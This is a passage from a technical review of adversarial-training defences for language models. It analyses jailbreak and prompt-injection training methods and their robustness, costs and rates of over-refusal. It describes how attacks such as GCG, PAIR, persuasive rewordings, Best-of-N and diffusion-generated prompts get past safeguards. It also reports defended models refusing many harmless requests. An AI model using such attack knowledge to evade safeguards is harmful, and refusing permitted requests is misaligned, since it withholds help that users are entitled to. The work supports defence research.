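A continuous attack can follow the gradient directly, without testing hundreds of candidates at each step as GCG does. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 runs the model forward 2,565 times and computes gradients five times for each attack, while a continuous attack needs ten of each. They also tried training with one large step instead of ten small ones, which made the model about as robust but slightly less useful.

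Their first algorithm, Continuous Adversarial Training (CAT), is otherwise close to R2D2, with the same toward loss and the same kind of harmless data, but its away loss is $\log p(y_{\text{comply}} \mid x+\delta)$ instead of $-\log(1-p(y_{\text{comply}} \mid x+\delta))$. The two losses behave very differently when the compliant opening is already improbable. If training lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.001, R2D2's away loss falls by 0.69, and a further drop in probability to one in a million lowers the loss by only 0.001. The same changes lower CAT's away loss by 6.2 and then by another 6.9.

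CAT keeps lowering the probability of answers that are already rare, which is useful against an attacker who can try thousands of times. But its away loss has no lower limit, so training could damage the model's other abilities by pushing those probabilities ever lower. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off, beyond which the loss changes at a thousandth of the normal rate. When they tried R2D2's version of the away loss in their own set-up, they couldn't get a model that was both robust and useful.

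The second algorithm, Continuous Adversarial Preference Optimisation (CAPO), needs no harmless data. It compares the model in training, $p_\theta$, with the original model, $p_0$:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{comply}} \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y_{\text{comply}} \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

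The quantity $h$ measures how much more strongly the trained model favours refusal under attack than the original model did without one. Suppose the original model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the compliant opening 0.001, and an attack changes these to 0.2 and 0.5. Then $h$ is about −7.7. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2, so the loss is about 94. Training could reach the target by raising the refusal's probability to 0.95 and cutting the compliant opening's to about 0.00014.

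Because the loss rises again when $h$ overshoots its target, training has a natural place to stop. Xhonneux and colleagues rely on this to keep the model close to the original. A smaller $\beta$ sets a higher target, and they found that it made models more robust and less useful. (They print a minus sign in front of this loss, apparently left over from a related method. Taken literally, it would drive $h$ away from the target.)

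It isn't obvious why training on continuous attacks should help against attacks made of real text. If two token vectors have a length of 1 and are at right angles, they are 1.41 apart, which is 28 times the maximum shift of 0.05. An attack in $T(x)$ can't turn one such token into another, let alone append 20 new ones. Xhonneux and colleagues report an encouraging correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under GCG. However, their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size gives with only four models.

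### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the model. The program leaves the token vectors alone and shifts the vectors that the model has computed by some later layer. If $h_\ell(x)$ stands for the vectors at layer $\ell$, a targeted version of the attack is

$$\delta^\star = \underset{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon}{\arg\max} \; \log p\big(y_{\text{comply}} \mid h_\ell(x) + \delta\big)$$

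The rest of the training step is the same. A later layer represents the meaning of a request more than its wording, so one shift there may represent many different prompts. But some shifts may not correspond to any prompt, in which case the model is trained against attacks that nobody could carry out.

Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed an untargeted form in 2024. Their attack lowers the probability of the desired answer, as in the original min-max formula, without aiming at a particular harmful one. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues proposed a targeted form that same year. Dékány and colleagues tested two variants that differ in how they protect usefulness. One trains on good answers to harmless requests, and the other penalises KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities on such requests have drifted from the original model's.

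### Combining rewordings with vector shifts

A small shift around the plain request "how do I do X?" doesn't resemble a request that someone has wrapped in a persuasive story. MixAT therefore rewords the request first and shifts the vectors of the new wording:

$$T_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \big\{x' + \delta : x' \in \mathcal{R}(x), \; \|\delta\|_2 \leq \epsilon\big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is a set of rewordings of the request $x$. Dékány and colleagues produce them with PAP, an attack that has a language model rephrase requests using 40 persuasion strategies, because these rewordings are varied and take little compute to produce. A mixing parameter $\alpha$, 0.5 by default, sets the probability that a batch uses reworded requests rather than plain ones. When $\alpha$ was high, models could become less robust to plain harmful requests because they saw too few of them in training.

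Rewording a request before applying the shift seems to matter. Dékány and colleagues also built DualAT, which trains on rewordings in some batches and on shifts around plain requests in others, but never combines the two. It was generally less robust than MixAT. Shifts around a reworded request produce training examples close to something that already looks like a jailbreak, and DualAT never trains on these examples.

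They also tried a mixture in which 10% of the samples were GCG strings, each with a continuous attack added. GCG ran for only 100 steps per string, but training still took about eight times as long.

### Sampling a wider range of prompts

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that a stronger inner loop can't fix a narrow training set. Models that withstand elaborate attacks sometimes comply when a user translates the request into another language or puts it in the past tense. These rewordings are ordinary sentences that were missing from the training data.

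Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates the missing prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary model writes from left to right, so it can produce an answer to a prompt but not readily the reverse. A diffusion model can fill in any part of a text, so the developer can fix a harmful answer and sample prompts that would plausibly lead to it. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{\text{comply}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y_{\text{comply}})} \Big[\max_{\delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

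where $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the sum of CAT's toward and away losses. The last term penalises drift from the original model on harmless prompts, with a weight of $\lambda$. In the main experiments, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best on the target model, which left 1,600 in total. They removed the limit on the size of the vector shifts, so only the number of steps restricts the continuous attack.

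A theorem supports the method. Let $M$ be the largest absolute value the loss can take, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average distance between the diffusion model's prompts and real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then the average loss on the generated prompts differs from that on real ones by at most $2M\varepsilon$. If $M$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the difference is at most 1.

The theorem is correct, but it gives developers limited assurance. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for real language, and $M$ can be very large because the logarithm of a small probability has no fixed limit. Keeping the best 16 prompts out of 1,000 also changes the distribution, so the theorem does not describe the prompts used in training. Most importantly, the theorem concerns an average. If the diffusion model never produced a phrasing that makes up 1% of real harmful prompts, $\varepsilon$ could be as low as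 0.01, yet an attacker could use that phrasing every time.

### Giving more weight to the hardest attacks

The methods above all average the loss over the attacks in a batch. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the attacks as they are and change the averaging. Their method, WARDEN, can therefore run on top of CAT, CAPO or MixAT. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on attack $i$ out of $n$, it minimises

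$$\min_{\lambda \geq 0} \Big\{ \lambda r + \tau \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\mathcal{L}_i/\tau} \Big\}, \qquad \tau = \lambda + \kappa$$

This comes from a worst-case problem, which is to find the attack weights that give the highest average loss while staying within a KL divergence of $r$ from equal weights. The small constant $\kappa$ keeps the calculation stable. In effect, each attack gets a weight proportional to $e^{\mathcal{L}_i/\tau}$.

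In the earlier example, the invented losses of prefix A were 0.05, 0.05 and 1.10, which average 0.40. With $\tau = 10$, the hardest attack gets 36% of the weight, slightly more than an equal share, and the logarithmic term is 0.41, close to the average. With $\tau = 0.5$, the hardest attack gets 80% of the weight and the term rises to 0.66. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the term approaches the worst loss, 1.10. WARDEN can therefore cover the whole range between the average and the worst case by varying $\tau$.

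Zhang and colleagues either learn $\lambda$ along with the model's weights or solve for the best value at every step. A fixed value did substantially worse. A harmless request mislabelled as harmful would also tend to have a high loss, so the method would give it extra weight, and they don't remove this risk.

### What the training costs

Dékány and colleagues estimated the cost of training Zephyr with several of these methods. The R2D2 figures are based on the time Mazeika and colleagues reported. The H200 is a newer Nvidia processor than the A100.

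| Method | What the inner loop changes | Processors and time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Attack string of real tokens | 8 A100s, 16 h | $192 |
| CAT | Token vectors | 2 A100s, 6 h 40 min | $20 |
| Latent adversarial training | Vectors in hidden layers | 1 H200, 1 h 40 min | $8 |
| MixAT | Wording and token vectors | 2 A100s, 4 h | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG | Wording, attack string and token vectors | 1 H200, 16 h | $80 |

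MixAT is cheaper than CAT despite its extra rewording because it trained for 300 updates instead of 760. Training a 32-billion-parameter model cost an estimated $113 with CAT and $53 with MixAT. These are small sums for a company, but the models are also small.

R2D2 cost about ten times as much as CAT by this estimate, far less than the factor of 299 that Xhonneux and colleagues report. They compare R2D2 with CAPO and count runs of the model, not money or time. They also assume that R2D2 used 2,000 updates with batches of 256, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with eight attacks at each. If Mazeika and colleagues' settings describe the whole run, R2D2's attacks needed about 10.3 million forward and backward passes, 19 times CAPO's total of 553,000. Continuous training clearly takes less compute, but how much less depends heavily on the set-up.

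Most of these runs also use LoRA, a technique that reduces the computing resources needed by training only a small set of added weights and freezing the original ones.

### Why short attacks might protect against long ones

Longer attack strings tend to be stronger, but they also take longer to optimise. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that a developer can protect against strings of length $M$ by training only on strings whose length grows like $\sqrt{M}$. Covering attacks four times as long would then require doubling the length used in training.

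The proof concerns a much simpler system than a chatbot. The model has a single linear attention layer, which lacks the step that turns attention scores into weights that add up to one. Its prompt contains $N$ worked examples of a regression problem, each a list of $d$ numbers $x_i$ with an answer $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. The hidden rule $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples to predict the answer for a new $x$. The attacker tries to make this prediction as wrong as possible by appending $M$ further examples and shifting each of their $x$ values by a distance of up to $\epsilon$.

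Fu and colleagues see an appended example as the counterpart of a token in an attack string, and the limit $\epsilon$ as the counterpart of a limited vocabulary. The exact training problem was too hard to solve, so they solved one with a simpler loss that is never lower than the true one. For the resulting model they prove that

$$\text{error under attack} \;\leq\; O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2 \, \frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

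where $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the attack lengths in training and testing, and $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors. The result assumes that attacks are not much longer than the original prompt and that $\epsilon$ grows like $\sqrt{d}$. With both lengths at 20, the fraction in the last term is 0.0025. If the attacker quadruples the length to 80, it rises to 0.04. Doubling the training length to 40 brings it back to 0.0025.

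The more exact bound behind this formula gives a better sense of scale. Take 100 examples of 20 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, set $\epsilon^2 = 20$, and let the attacker append 100 more examples. (These figures are worked out from Fu and colleagues' theorems and do not appear in their paper.)

| Attack length in training | Bound on the error | Size of predictions without an attack, relative to the correct answer |
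|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,802 | 83% |
| 10 | 240 | 22% |
| 20 | 67 | 8% |
| 100 | 40 | 1% |

Training on attacks a tenth as long as the attacker's reduces the bound by over 90%, which supports the main claim. The last column shows that the model achieves this by learning to give less weight to its examples and to predict values close to zero, with or without an attack. Always predicting zero would give an error of only 10 here, lower than any bound in the table. The theory shows that short attacks in training can make this simple model much harder to mislead, but not that the model stays useful. In a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to predicting close to zero would be over-refusal.

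Fu and colleagues also tested the claim on five real models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each with GCG strings of six lengths from 5 to 50 tokens and attacked it with strings of eight lengths from 5 to 120 tokens. Under GCG attacks, the ASR rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on every model, with correlations above 0.7. For four other attacks that append a string, the correlation was strong on some models and absent on others. In many of the cases with no correlation, training had already brought the ASR close to zero, which left little variation to explain.

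This is good evidence that training on short attacks helps a model resist longer ones. It is weaker evidence for the square-root relationship, because a positive correlation would also appear if protection depended on some other power of the attack length.

Using shorter strings reduces training time modestly. Training Vicuna took 10.2 hours with 5-token strings, 13.8 hours with 20-token strings and 20.4 hours with 50-token strings. Shortening the strings from 50 tokens to 20 therefore saves about a third of the time, and shortening them to 5 saves half.

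### Extending the theory to continuous attacks

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, address the puzzle of why vector shifts should protect against real text. They add a layer to the linear model that first converts each $x_i$ into a vector by multiplying it by a matrix $W_E$, much as a chatbot converts tokens. In training, the attacker shifts these vectors by up to $\epsilon$. In testing, the attacker changes up to $M$ of the original inputs by up to $\rho$, without access to the vectors. Their bound on the error is

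$$O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much $W_E$ stretches or shrinks inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. Since $\epsilon$ is in the denominator, larger shifts in training lower the bound for attacks on the input.

How much these shifts lower the bound depends on the smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$. Fu and Wang use $\epsilon = 0.05$, and $0.05^4$ is about 0.000006. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, shifts of this size leave the bound practically unchanged. If it is 0.01, they cut the first term by a factor of about 600. The explanation therefore works best for a model whose matrix shrinks some directions nearly to zero, because a small shift in the vector then corresponds to a large change in the input.

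The bound also suggests that very large and very small singular values are both harmful, so Fu and Wang add a penalty on their variance to CAT's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER-CAT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} + \beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma})^2$$

where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the mean singular value. The penalty is cheap. On Llama-2, training took 1,100 seconds with it and 934 without. Fu and Wang report a better balance between robustness and usefulness than with CAT, but the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty. They gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and only 0.1 in their own method, and a lower weight could by itself leave a model more useful. When they varied $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1.0, the results changed little, which they attribute to the way their optimiser rescales gradients. A run with the same weight of 0.1 and no penalty would show whether the singular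 values have anything to do with the improvement.

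## Does adversarial training protect against attacks the model was not trained on?

Adversarial training can fail to protect image classifiers against attacks they were not trained on. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The attacker in training could change pixel values as long as the total change $\delta$ stayed small, with $\|\delta\|_2 \leq 0.5$. The trained classifier correctly labelled 91.2% of unaltered pictures and 69.7% of pictures under this attack. Its accuracy was only 2.1% against StAdv, an attack that shifts parts of the picture slightly instead of altering pixel values, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing.

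Training on the new attack afterwards raised accuracy against StAdv to 54.5%, but accuracy against the original attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5%.

Dai and colleagues did better by adding a penalty to the original training, based on how far the known attack can move the classifier's output scores. Accuracy against StAdv then reached 48.2% without any training on StAdv, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by less than two points. A theorem supports the penalty. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the average distances by which two attacks can move the output scores, the average losses under the two attacks satisfy

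$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \;\leq\; M\,(d_1 + d_2) + D$$

where $M$ measures how sharply the loss can change and $D$ allows for the limited number of test pictures. The developer can reduce the distance for the known attack, but the other distance belongs to an attack that nobody has tried yet. The penalty therefore makes protection against new attacks more likely without guaranteeing it.

### Why language has no comparable boundary

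The limit on $\delta$ is useful because a tiny change to a picture of a cat leaves it a picture of a cat. The limit also lets the developer state exactly which changes the training covers and check whether a given attack is among them.

Distance between texts is a much poorer guide to meaning. Changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, while a translation can change every token and leave the request the same. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues also point out that safety training has a different aim for a chatbot than for a classifier. The chatbot should not produce harmful content in response to any prompt, so the attacker doesn't have to stay near a particular request. The set of possible attacks is every prompt that fits into the model's input. Strings of 20 tokens, persuasive rewordings and small vector shifts each cover a small part of that set.

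Attacks can be classified by why they work. A model-specific prompt exploits a quirk of one model and seldom works on others. A data-specific prompt is text that plausibly comes before harmful content in ordinary language, so it tends to work on many models, because they have learned from much the same data. Most work on adversarial training has focused on model-specific prompts.

### Each method does best against its own kind of attack

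In *MIXAT*, Dékány and colleagues compared most of the methods from the previous section in a single test. They used 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, none about copyright, and had a language model judge the answers. The table gives results in percent. "At least one" also counts TAP, AutoDAN and the plain requests. The last column is the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding XSTest requests that the model answered.

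| Model and defence | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | At least one | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, none | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Zephyr, R2D2 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 45.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Zephyr, CAT | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Zephyr, PAP rewordings only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Zephyr, MixAT | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
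| Zephyr, MixAT with GCG | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3, none | 45.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3, RPO | 35.0 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 100 | 100 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3, PAT | 42.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 60.0 | 72.5 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3, CAT | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3, latent adversarial training | 22.5 | 20.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3, MixAT | 0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
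| Llama 3, MixAT with GCG | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 15.0 | 47.6 |

GCG, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN were adaptive in the sense that they optimised against each defended model. However, nobody designed a new attack for any of these defences, and GCG ran for its usual 500 steps. The test was independent for every method except MixAT and its variants, but Dékány and colleagues developed MixAT and so had an interest in the older methods doing badly.

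R2D2, which is trained on GCG strings, is the model here most similar to Dai and colleagues' classifier. GCG never succeeded against it, while PAP's persuasive rewordings succeeded on 65% of requests. R2D2's apparent protection against PAIR, another unfamiliar attack, depended on the requests. PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests from HarmBench but 87.5% of the 40 harmful requests that Dékány and colleagues took from XSTest. TAP succeeded on 62.5% of the XSTest requests.

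Training on rewordings alone had the opposite pattern on Zephyr. It nearly stopped PAP from working, but GCG and human-written jailbreaks still succeeded on more than half the requests. On Qwen2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model, the same training raised AutoDAN's success rate from 17.5% to 55%, and for every request, at least one attack succeeded.

CAT's results are more encouraging, but only for some attacks. It trains only on continuous attacks, which are vector shifts that match no real text, yet its protection transferred to discrete attacks. GCG and human-written jailbreaks each succeeded on 5% of requests to Zephyr. The protection did not extend to attacks in which a language model rewrites the request. On Llama 3, one such attack, PAIR, succeeded on 70% of requests with CAT and 67.5% without it.

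CAT's at-least-one ASR of 82.5% on Llama 3 was also no better than PAT's 72.5%, so changing the weights gave no better worst-case protection than adding a prefix in this test. (When Dékány and colleagues optimised a PAT prefix themselves, its figure was 82.5% as well.)

Latent adversarial training did much better than CAT on Llama 3, at 40%, but only in the version its developers released. When Dékány and colleagues trained their own version with the public code, the figure was 67.5%, and the score on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, fell from 79.1% to 57.9%. On Zephyr, they could not find settings that made the model both robust and useful.

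Results for a partly robust model can vary a lot between runs. Dékány and colleagues generated the attacks on the same CAT model three times, and PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded (the at-least-one ASR) was 70%, 40% and 55%. A developer who saw only the 5% run might have concluded that CAT stops nearly all PAIR attacks.

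### How far MixAT closes the gap

MixAT trains models on reworded requests with shifts added to their vectors. This made the models much more robust than training on rewordings or vector shifts alone. The at-least-one attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, was 15% on Zephyr, 25% on Llama 3, 15% on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 7.5% on the 32-billion-parameter version. With CAT, which uses only vector shifts, the rates for the two Qwen models were 92.5% and 82.5%.

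With 40 requests, 15% is six successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 29%. A larger test supports the result. It used 240 HarmBench requests, each tried in plain form and with four kinds of attack. At least one attempt succeeded for 6.7% of the requests with MixAT and 56.2% with CAT. Dékány and colleagues left GCG out of this test because it would have taken six days per model on one processor.

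That omission matters because GCG is MixAT's main weakness. GCG accounted for most of the remaining successful attacks on Zephyr, with success rates of 12.5%, 17.5% and 15% in three runs. On the MixAT version of Llama 3, its success depended on adapting the attack to the model. GCG strings optimised on three versions of Zephyr never worked, while strings optimised on the Llama 3 model worked on 22.5% of requests.

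Dékány and colleagues added GCG strings to MixAT's training for three models, which reduced GCG's success rate to 2.5% on each. Because these models had been trained on GCG, the improvement is little evidence about whether they would resist an unfamiliar attack. The researchers also did not test GCG with a larger budget than usual.

The main results come from models compressed to four bits per weight in both training and testing. Without compression, MixAT's at-least-one ASR on Zephyr was 22.5% instead of 15%, and CAT's was 90% instead of 67.5%. MixAT still did better than CAT, but a company that runs the uncompressed model should expect somewhat weaker protection than the main results suggest.

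### Prompts that look like ordinary language

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues tested whether these methods withstand the data-specific prompts that they think developers have neglected. They used the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench and scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a judge that rates each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1. They counted scores above 0.5 as successful attacks.

Two of their attacks are new to this comparison. Best-of-N tries many random alterations of the request and succeeds if any of them works. Inpainting uses prompts that a diffusion language model generates from a harmful answer, the same kind that DAT trains on. The table gives the results for Llama 3 in percent. The "at least one" figures also include repeated plain requests.

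| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit Breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
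| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

MixAT, the best of the earlier methods, fails on 77% of requests under the Inpainting attack, even though most of these methods look close to fully robust against the other attacks in the table. This is strong evidence that low success rates for GCG and PAIR don't establish robustness in general.

Circuit Breakers was also vulnerable to Best-of-N, which succeeded on 56% of requests even though it uses no gradients and learns from the model only which attempts worked. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on every request, so two separate teams have now beaten the method. Testing with GCG alone would have given an ASR of 3%. Circuit Breakers has no inner loop, so its failure isn't direct evidence about adversarial training, but it does count against the hope that changing a model's internal vectors can stop harmful answers whatever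 the prompt.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues' own method, DAT, reduced the at-least-one attack success rate to 36% on Llama 3 and 18% on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, compared with 77% and 75% for MixAT. The comparison favours DAT because Inpainting is a familiar attack for it. Three of DAT's developers also helped develop Inpainting.

Training on generated prompts without vector shifts reduced Inpainting's success rate to 23%, but Best-of-N still succeeded on 88% of requests. The low success rates of GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N against the full DAT method are better evidence of transfer, but CAT already had similar rates. Most of DAT's advantage over CAT therefore comes from training on the type of prompt used in the hardest test.

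The main comparison includes no translated or past-tense requests, so it doesn't show whether DAT protects against the two failures that motivated it. DAT should help if diffusion models produce such phrasings often enough, but this would need testing.

Training on more generated prompts did help against Inpainting. Raising the number per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the attack's success rate on Llama 3 from 54% to 22%. The quality of the prompts mattered even more than their number. After training on the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000, the success rate was 61%, adjusted for the share of harmless requests the model answered.

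The at-least-one figure is an upper bound on robustness, not a lower bound as they describe it, because another attack could only add successes. The same applies to their own 36% and 18%.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues had not worked on MixAT, latent adversarial training or Circuit Breakers, but two of them had worked on CAT, so the team had no obvious reason to make CAT look bad. For this test, they removed CAT's cut-off on the loss and replaced its ordinary loss on harmless data with a KL penalty, so the 88% is a result for an updated version.

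### Does giving more weight to hard attacks help?

WARDEN, which gives more weight to the attacks with the highest loss, reduced the average attack success rate in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests. The tests used 40 HarmBench requests, and the average covered plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The largest reductions were for CAPO. On Mistral, the average fell from 44.1% to 20.6% when the program solved for the best weighting at every step. On Zephyr, it fell from 22.6% to 12.1%.

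With the baseline, CAPO without WARDEN, Mistral still answered 67.5% of plain harmful requests, though AutoDAN succeeded on only 25%. On Llama-2, CAPO's average was already zero. How well CAPO works evidently depends heavily on the model, or on how well the retrained version matches the original.

The gains were smaller for CAT and MixAT. The average attack success rate against CAT on Mistral fell from 10% to 5.6%, mostly because GCG's success rate dropped from 32.5% to 17.5%. The average against MixAT on Llama 3 fell from 3.1% to 1.3% because GCG succeeded on two requests instead of five.

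These tests leave out PAP, PAIR, TAP and Inpainting, which had by far the most success against CAT elsewhere, so they can't show whether WARDEN helps where CAT is weakest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to hard examples doesn't guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks. Weighting can't make up for a kind of attack that is missing from the training set.

Their attacks also seem to have been fairly weak against Llama 3. GCG succeeded on 10% of requests to the undefended model, whereas Dékány and colleagues, also using 40 HarmBench requests, reported 47.5% for the same model. It is hard to measure how much a defence helps when the undefended model already resists most of the attacks.

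### How much of the protection is over-refusal?

R2D2 illustrates the concern best. It answered only 30% of 40 simple harmless questions phrased like HarmBench requests, and 33.6% of the harmless XSTest requests. Part of its low ASR must come from refusing most questions that resemble test requests. Even so, PAIR got it to give harmful answers to most of the harmful XSTest requests.

Models trained with CAT answered more of the simple questions (97.5% for Zephyr) but only about half of the XSTest requests. A developer who checked usefulness with the simple questions alone would have missed most of the over-refusal. On Llama 3, CAT cut the share of XSTest requests the model answered from 98% to 48.4% without protecting it against PAIR.

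WARDEN's results on Llama 3 look like different points on one trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless questions. The first column is the average attack success rate (ASR), and the second is the share of the 40 simple harmless questions that the model answered.

| Version of CAT on Llama 3 | Average ASR (%) | Harmless questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained by Zhang and colleagues | 6.25 | 100 |
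| WARDEN, solved weighting | 4.5 | 100 |
| CAT as originally released | 1.25 | 85 |
| WARDEN, learned weighting | 0 | 65 |

The solved version of WARDEN improves on two training runs of plain CAT, but by less than those runs differ from each other. The learned version reaches zero, but it refuses over a third of the harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues discuss this case as the main exception to an otherwise good balance. Their results for CAPO on Zephyr are worse. The share of harmless questions answered falls from 97.5% to 55% with the learned weighting and to 47.5% with the solved one. CAPO includes no harmless data, which may explain why putting extra weight on hard attacks lowered the share so much. On Mistral, however, the same change lowered it only from 97.5% to 95%.

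Dékány and colleagues claim that MixAT has the best balance of robustness and usefulness. Its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed within about two points of the undefended models', but the quality of its conversations dropped more. Its MT-Bench grade fell from 7.3 to 5.6 out of ten on Llama 3 and from 8.5 to 6.2 on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, while CAT's grades were 6.6 and 7.2. MixAT is much more robust than CAT, but its answers on these two models were noticeably worse.

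Its over-refusal varies widely between training runs. Three runs on Zephyr that differed only in their random starting points answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the harmless XSTest requests. The at-least-one ASR, counting only PAIR and GCG, was 12.5% each time. This suggests that a developer could train several versions and keep the one that refuses the fewest harmless requests. The variation between runs also makes small differences between methods on XSTest nearly meaningless if each paper reports only one run.

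Later methods have tried several ways to limit over-refusal:

- Dékány and colleagues multiply the added LoRA weights by a constant after training. Values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of MixAT's robustness on Zephyr with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 caused the model to refuse too much. The developer can adjust this without training again.
- Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues varied the strength of DAT's KL penalty and compared methods at similar rates of over-refusal. Near the original model's level of helpfulness, DAT was about as robust to Inpainting as earlier methods were at their more restrictive settings.
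- Circuit Breakers has the highest XSTest score of any defence in Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues' comparison. They warn against reading much into it because its training data includes XSTest.

Comparing methods at the same level of over-refusal is the most convincing of these answers, since it separates a better method from a stricter one. It still leaves DAT's main version with a substantial cost. On Llama 3, that version answered 46.4% of XSTest requests, compared with 66.0% for the undefended model. (Dékány and colleagues report 98% for the undefended model, so the two teams must have scored the answers differently, and only comparisons within one table are safe.)

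### A better result, for prompt injection

Some of the best results for adversarial training come from work on a related problem, prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material that the model reads. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tackles this problem, starting from Meta-SecAlign, a defence that trains on injections written to a fixed pattern. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, such injections succeed against Meta-SecAlign on only 1.8% of test examples, but an adaptive search succeeds on 89.1%.

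Chen and colleagues made two changes. First, they added an inner loop in which PAIR makes up to 240 attempts per training example to find an injection that works on the current model. The model then trains on the best injection found.

The second change was to the loss. Let $y_{\text{good}}$ be an answer to the user's task, $y_{\text{bad}}$ an answer that follows the injection, $x_{\text{inj}}$ the input with the injection and $x_{\text{clean}}$ the same input without it. With $p_\theta$ for the model in training and $p_0$ for the original, SecPO minimises

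$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{good}} \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_0(y_{\text{good}} \mid x_{\text{clean}})} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_0(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right)$$

Meta-SecAlign's loss uses $x_{\text{inj}}$, the input containing the injection, in all four places, so it keeps the trained model close to the original model's behaviour after the injection has misled it. SecPO instead compares the trained model with the original model's behaviour when there is no injection, which is the behaviour the developer wants.

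Suppose an injection lowers the original model's probability of the good answer from 0.9 to 0.01 and raises that of the bad answer from 0.0001 to 0.9. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression in brackets starts at zero under the old loss and at about −1.36 under the new one, so the example initially influences the weights about 1.6 times as much under the new loss. If an injection hardly affects the original model, the two losses are almost the same. SecPO therefore concentrates training on the injections that work, much as WARDEN does for jailbreaks.

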